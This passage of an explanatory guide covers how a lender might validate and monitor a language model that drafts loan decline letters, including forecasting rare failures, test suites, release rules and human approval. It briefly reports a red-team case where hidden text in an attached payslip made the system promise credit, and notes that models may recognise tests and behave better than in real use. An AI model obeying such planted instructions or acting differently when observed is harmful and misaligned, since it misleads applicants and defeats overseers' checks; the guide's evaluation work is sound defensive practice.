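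*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with automated searches for failures. As a search concentrates on prompts that cause failures, it reveals more about where and how a model fails, but no longer shows how likely those failures are.

An adversarial suite can poorly indicate whether failures are becoming more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared tests on challenging prompts with replays of past conversations, for types of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the types that both methods covered, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replays predicted it 92% of the time.

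Replays can also badly mispredict how often a failure occurs. They predicted that a misbehaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, whereas hidden instructions could reach the lender's system through attached payslips. The lender should therefore replay complete applications through its real document reader and retrieval step.

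### Forecasting rare failures

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean letters support a claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Researchers can sometimes learn about rarer failures by measuring how close a system comes to failing on each input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given input produces the failure, which they call its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

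1. Draw a test set from the same kinds of input that the system will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each input.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of inputs with a higher score.
5. To forecast the riskiest of *n* inputs, set *S* to 1/*n*, solve for ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert the score back to a probability.

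The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow a predictable pattern even when the rest of the data doesn't. Engineers use the theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from less than a century of records.

Suppose the lender measures, for each of 1,000 applications, the chance that the letter invents a bankruptcy. About one application in 100 has a chance of at least 0.01% (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of the 1,000 has a chance of 0.1% (10⁻³). The size of the exponent therefore shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the number of applications grows tenfold. On a straight line through these two points, it shrinks by a quarter again at 10,000 applications, from 3 to 2.25, which gives a chance of about 0.56%. The riskiest of 40,000 applications would have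 about a 1.3% chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A tenfold error is still large for a lender that needs to know whether to expect one bad letter a year or ten.

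The measurements can also require many drafts. To see one failure from an application with a 0.01% chance, the lender would need about 10,000 drafts on average, or ten million for 1,000 applications. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the model. But an invented bankruptcy can be worded in many ways, and the probability of one output wouldn't cover them all. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

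*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions that can make these forecasts fail. The line has to stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test set has to include the kinds of input that will carry the most risk in use. The second assumption is a problem for the lender. If one application in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A year's 40,000 applications would contain about four. A line fitted to ordinary applications can't predict how the system will respond to those four.

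Schwarzer and Niekum also found large errors with real prompts. They used chatbot prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. Jones and colleagues' forecasts worked better, possibly because their requests were more alike than real users' prompts. They had generated all the requests for each substance by giving a model a single instruction.

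Neither assumption covers a change in the inputs after testing. Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

### Other ways to estimate rare failures

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of drafts needed with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal calculations to create a version that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model writes text *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original writes it, the estimated failure rate from *k* texts is

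(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model promises credit in 200 of 1,000 drafts, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those drafts. The estimated failure rate is 0.2 / 2,000, or 0.01%.

In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. But it requires access to the model's internal weights, which a lender that rents a model from a vendor usually doesn't have. It also estimates the failure rate for only one input at a time. Angell and colleagues used the results to forecast the worst case on unseen requests with good accuracy, but they had randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests between the tested and unseen groups. Most of the "unseen" requests were therefore rewordings of requests that had been tested.

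Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's responses. It breaks a rare event into increasingly severe stages and estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before. If the chance is 10% at each of four stages, the event's probability is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. They applied the method to excessively long output on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they generated the prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". To use the method for its letters, the lender would need a way to generate realistic applications and a score for how close each letter comes to failing.

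### A public suite: AILuminate

Public suites let people compare models from different companies. One of the best known is AILuminate. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released version 1.0 in December 2024. That version has more than 24,000 prompts covering 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice, such as on finance and health. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

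A group of automated judges decides whether each response breaks the rules for its category. The system receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". It can earn the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other grades depend on how the system compares with reference models.

Version 1.0 tests single exchanges rather than long conversations, and its judges can make mistakes. The study of inconsistent judges also criticises AILuminate and similar suites for treating refusal as the only desired response. That makes them less useful to the lender, whose system has to write a letter and give the correct reasons. A good grade might help the lender choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the letters match the decision records.

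### How suites lose their value

If engineers fix each failed case individually, the attack success rate falls even if the underlying weakness remains. Schwarzer and Niekum saw a more extreme version of this when they trained a model to make their risk forecast more accurate. Without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of the model revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They recommend also checking a trained model with measurements not used in its training.

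The lender can do this by keeping half of its cases hidden from its engineers and running them only before a release. The drawback is that engineers can't fix a fault they aren't allowed to examine. Once they have seen a hidden case, it belongs with the open ones, and someone has to write a replacement.

Test cases can also leak into a model's training data if the lender publishes them or sends them to a vendor that trains on customers' inputs. A later model may then learn the right responses to those particular cases. The lender can keep the suite private and use a contract to stop the vendor from training on it. It can also write new cases that are as difficult as the old ones and compare the results. If 4 of 200 old cases make the model fail and 18 of 200 new ones do, the old cases have probably become too easy through leakage or tuning. Keeping the suite private makes it harder for outsiders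 to check, but the lender could still show it to examiners.

Attackers change their methods, so a suite that never changes will only test for old attacks. Adding new red-team findings can keep it current. But if the lender replaces too many cases at once, it won't know whether a change in the success rate came from the system or from the cases. It could keep a fixed core for comparisons over time, add a changing set of new attacks, and report the success rate for each separately.

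Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. The study of simulated deployment found that GPT-5-series models showed signs of recognising a test far more often in traditional evaluations than in replays of real conversations, where the rate was close to that in real use. This suggests that replays are less prone to the problem, although a model could recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

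The lender's made-up applicants may be easy to recognise if they all have round incomes, live at "1 Test Street" and work for employers that don't exist. The lender could instead take real applications, remove the personal details and insert the attack. This takes more work and creates a privacy risk, since an unusual combination of job, town and debts can identify someone even without a name. The lender could limit that risk by changing those details, as long as it also updates the decision record to match.

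## Deciding on release and reviewing the system in use

The lender now has a sampled error rate, a log of red-team findings and test suite results. It needs a rule, written before testing, for using all three to decide whether to release the system.

### An acceptance rule for the decline letters

The rule could require that, at 95% confidence, the upper bound on the rate of material errors is below 3% for all letters and below 6% for complex ones. It could also require that no critical red-team finding, such as a promise of credit, is still open and that the system does at least as well on the test suite as the last version.

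The system has to pass every part, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. This rule doesn't make a false pass more likely, because a system with a true error rate of 6% in complex letters still has at most a 5% chance of meeting the limit for those letters. But good systems will fail more often because they have more parts to pass.

The review of 188 standard and 112 complex letters found two and seven errors. Because the lender sampled complex letters more heavily, it can't calculate the overall bound from nine errors in 300. One suitable approximation is

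estimate + √(Σ *W*²(*U* − *p*)²),

where *W* is each stratum's share of all letters, *p* its observed error rate and *U* its exact upper bound. With bounds of 3.3% and 11.4% for the two strata, this gives 2.1% + 2.1% = 4.2%.

| Requirement | First result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 3%, all letters | Estimate 2.1%, upper bound 4.2% | Fail |
| Upper bound below 6%, complex letters | Estimate 6.3%, upper bound 11.4% | Fail |
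| No open critical finding | Hidden text in a payslip produced a promise of credit | Fail |
| No regression on the suite | 30 of 1,000 letters failed, with no earlier version to compare | Baseline for the next version |

The lender should not release this system. The payslip finding would block the release even if reviewers had found no errors at all.

The drafting model doesn't need to read payslips, so the engineers can give it only the relevant figures from the decision record. Suppose five of the seven errors in complex letters were omissions of reasons that an underwriter had added by hand. The engineers could pass those reasons to the model as a separate list and have ordinary software check that each one appears in the letter. The name test suggested that applicants' names affected the letters, so the engineers can remove names from the model's input and insert them after drafting.

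The lender then needs fresh cases, because the engineers have seen the old ones. It could draw 300 standard and 150 complex letters, which would take about 75 hours to review. If reviewers found two errors in the standard letters and three in the complex ones, the upper bounds would be 2.2% overall and 5.1% for complex letters, and the system would meet both limits. A repaired system with true error rates of 0.5% and 2% would have about an 80% chance of meeting both. The red team should also look for new ways to get text to the model, since repeating the original attack would test only one route.

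The lender's definition of a regression in the suite has to allow for random variation. With 50 cases run 20 times each, it could count a case as worse if it previously had no failures and now has at least three. If every case had a constant 1% failure rate, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one would trigger this rule. A case whose failure rate had risen to 20% would trigger it about 79% of the time. For attacks that could cause critical harm, a single failure should count as a regression.

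### Keeping attacks out of the sampled rate

Averaging the random sample with the attack results would produce an error rate that doesn't apply to any group of applicants. If the lender added 1,000 error-free letters from the attacks to the 300 reviewed ones, the error rate would fall from 3% to 0.7%, even though ordinary letters had not improved. The lender could make the rate as low as it liked by adding easy attacks.

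Averaging would also hide a critical finding. One promise of credit among 1,300 letters is less than 0.1%, but anyone who learned how to trigger it could do so again. The lender therefore needs a limit on how often ordinary letters fail and a separate ban on releasing a system with a known critical weakness. An attack that appears in the random sample still counts towards the sampled rate, because it was part of real use.

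### Independent challenge

The people who built the system, or whose targets depend on its release, shouldn't decide whether the evidence is good enough. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, the insurance company AIUC recommends that the unit using a system present its tests and remaining risks, and that independent validators examine them before those accountable decide whether to deploy it. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025), a consultancy white paper, also calls for independent experts and warns against relying on a vendor's own safeguards.

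At the lender, the challengers could be compliance or model-risk staff who don't report to the head of lending. They should redraw the sample from the recorded seed, recalculate the bounds, reread every failed letter and try some of their own attacks. They should also question the rule, including the choice of 3% as the limit.

The challengers could reread 60 randomly chosen letters that the reviewers had passed. If they found no errors, they could conclude only that fewer than about 5% of the passed letters were bad. This check can expose a careless review, but it is too small to confirm an error rate near 1%.

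### The validation file

An outsider may want to check the arithmetic, judge the letters again or repeat the whole test, and each requires different records.

| What an outsider wants to repeat | What the file must hold |
|---|---|
| The calculation | The dated plan, sampling frame, random seed, stratum weights and every verdict before discussion |
| The judgements | The letters, applications and decision records, with the rubric and the reviewers' training examples |
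| The drafting | The model version, prompt, settings, filter and retrieved documents |
| The adversarial tests | The full red-team log, the suite, the number of runs and the method of judging |
| The decision | Earlier failed attempts, open findings, the challengers' objections and the name of the person who approved the release |

The original letters are the most important part of the file, because an outsider who runs the system again will probably get different letters, or none if the vendor has withdrawn the model. Once the system is in use, the lender should also keep a record of approvals, overrides and system changes, which the National Law Review includes among the evidence a bank may need to reconstruct an output.

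### Which changes require new validation

Breeden argues that validation before release gives only a temporary guarantee and that monitoring should take priority. He bases this partly on the claim that language models continuously learn from new data. That generally doesn't apply to a lender using a fixed version, which doesn't change as it writes letters. But the vendor can replace that version, and the lender's documents and applicants will change too.

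The OCC suggests that a bank may reassess a use case when material changes occur, according to Morrison Foerster. The lender could decide in advance which changes qualify:

| Change | New validation |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates or replaces the model | The full acceptance rule, including a fresh sample and a short red-team exercise |
| The lender changes the prompt or filter | The suite first, then a fresh sample |
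| The system uses a new data source | Attacks through that source, related suite cases and a sample of the letters it affects |
| The system serves a new user group, such as business applicants | A separate stratum with its own error limit, plus new suite cases |

Fully reviewing every small change to the prompt is expensive, so the lender could collect several changes and validate them together. It could treat a corrected spelling mistake as minor and run only the suite, but it should define what counts as minor before anyone asks for an exemption.

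Steptoe points out that an AI agent's risk can also change when it gains new permissions, even if the model stays the same. For example, if the lender starts letting its system send letters without approval, it needs to reconsider the evidence for release.

Vendors may also update models without making the change obvious. The lender can require advance notice in its contract and run part of the suite every week. If the results change unexpectedly, the lender has reason to ask the vendor what happened.

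### Monitoring with a small random sample

After release, the lender could review 100 randomly chosen letters a month, which would take about 17 hours. It should also read letters that applicants complain about or an automated judge flags. Reading these additional letters can reveal a new kind of error and identify applicants who need a corrected letter, but only the random sample can be used to estimate the error rate, so the lender should keep the two sets of results separate. A letter in the random sample still counts towards the rate if the applicant complains about it.

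Monthly results vary a lot. If the true error rate stayed at 1% and the lender investigated every month with two or more errors, it would have a 26% chance of a false alarm each month, or about three false alarms a year. A better rule would accumulate evidence over a quarter. The lender could raise an alarm if it finds at least

- four errors in the first 100 letters,
- six errors in the first 200, or
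- seven errors in all 300.

The count resets each quarter. The lender can calculate the chance of an alarm by adding the probabilities of all sequences of monthly counts that stay below the limits and subtracting the total from 1.

| True error rate | Alarm after month 1 | Alarm by month 2 | Alarm by month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 14% | 25% | 43% |
| 3% | 35% | 59% | 81% |
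| 4% | 57% | 83% | 96% |

At a true rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate is 4.7% a quarter and about 17% a year. The rule usually detects an increase to 4% within two months, but it misses an increase to 2% in more than half of quarters. To detect smaller changes, the lender has to read more letters or accept more false alarms. The sample contains only about 20 complex letters a month, so a useful estimate for that stratum would take most of a year.

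After an alarm, the lender should draw a fresh sample to estimate the current error rate, since the letters that triggered the alarm are likely to overstate it. If a letter promises credit or contains another applicant's data, the lender should act immediately, whatever the monthly count.

Breeden recommends setting limits in advance for switching a system off and having a fallback that works at short notice. Otherwise, he warns, managers will be under pressure to leave a faulty system running. If staff wrote the letters instead, at 20 minutes each, the work would take about 53 hours every working day. A simpler fallback would be a form that ordinary software fills with the reasons from the decision record. The lender could use it for a few letters each month to check that it still works.

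### Checking every letter before it goes out

Monitoring measures how well the system performs, but it stops very few bad letters. At a 1% error rate, about 400 of the year's letters would be bad, and the monthly samples would include only about 12 of them. To keep the rest from reaching applicants, a person or a program has to check every letter before the lender sends it.

Policies can blur the distinction between evaluating a process and correcting its output. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) suggests that sampling may be sufficient human review for repetitive processes, such as AI-assisted text recognition. Reviewing a sample can show that such a process works well enough, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the documents nobody reads.

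The number of letters that approvers reject is also a poor measure of the error rate, because it leaves out the faulty letters they approve. If they reject 200 of 40,000 drafts for material errors, but a random sample shows such errors in 1.6% of the approved letters, they have caught about 24% of the drafts with material errors. The lender therefore needs to sample letters after approval to learn what applicants receive.

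### How often approvers miss errors

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the ratings and asked the experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They also rarely revised their own ratings, so noticing a problem didn't necessarily lead them to act on it.

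If the lender's approvers performed similarly on drafts with a 2% error rate, they would approve 448 of the 800 bad letters each year and hold up about 3,900 correct ones. These figures are only illustrative, because rating a video is quite different from comparing a letter with a decision record. The lender can measure its own approvers by planting errors in some letters, as long as it removes those letters before they reach an applicant.

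An earlier experiment found an even larger effect with medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The study can't be used to predict how many errors approvers would miss in practice, because the system was simulated and its error rate was artificially high, but it does show that expertise offers only partial protection.

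Reviewers can also check less when they are overconfident in a system. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment on AI-drafted briefs, some reviewers were told the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The paper compares this behaviour with that of automated judges, so its percentages shouldn't be used as miss rates for human staff. Still, the lender should be careful about telling approvers that its system passed validation with an error rate near 1%.

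Human review can work well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors were common, and a misheard word may be easier to notice than a plausible false reason. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, which is a concern for letters with missing reasons. Breeden cites studies of airport security and weapons-part inspection in which people missed more defects when defects were rare. If a drafting system improves, approvers could therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

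### A health-care example and the OCC's warning

Some health providers have clinicians check AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed such drafts in primary care, including 139 replies to general messages and 62 to clerical ones. It found limitations in how the drafts delivered information in 40.3% of the general replies and 53.2% of the clerical ones. The samples were small, so the 13-point gap could be due to chance. These percentages don't measure factual errors, since an accurate reply can still fail to give patients what they need. The model could see patients' medications but not their clinic notes, so missing data may have caused some of the problems.

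*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in live pilots, clinicians seldom used these drafts and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Clinicians often felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. The lender could track how often its approvers edit letters, but it should also record why they made each change. Otherwise, it can't tell whether an approver corrected a reason given in the letter or changed the tone.

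The OCC warns in its framework that high-volume approvals may make human oversight less effective, according to the National Law Review. Reviewers may need enough expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's phrase "a nominal click" for the kind of approval banks should avoid.

Spending ten minutes on each of the lender's 160 or so daily letters would take about 27 hours, more than three people could do in a working day. A single approver would have only three minutes per letter and would probably skim many of them. If the lender can't provide enough staff, it could send only the complex letters for approval, about 32 a day, and use software to compare the reasons in every standard letter with the decision record. It would still have to include both groups in its random sample.

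The lender needs separate evidence before it drops human approval for the standard letters. *Counting the Bandages* recommends setting the error rate below which skipping approval is acceptable, then using the rule of three to work out how many letters to check. For a limit of 0.1%, the lender would need to check about 3,000 standard letters and find no errors. Reading them would take 500 hours, compared with about 5,300 hours to approve all 32,000 standard letters in a year.
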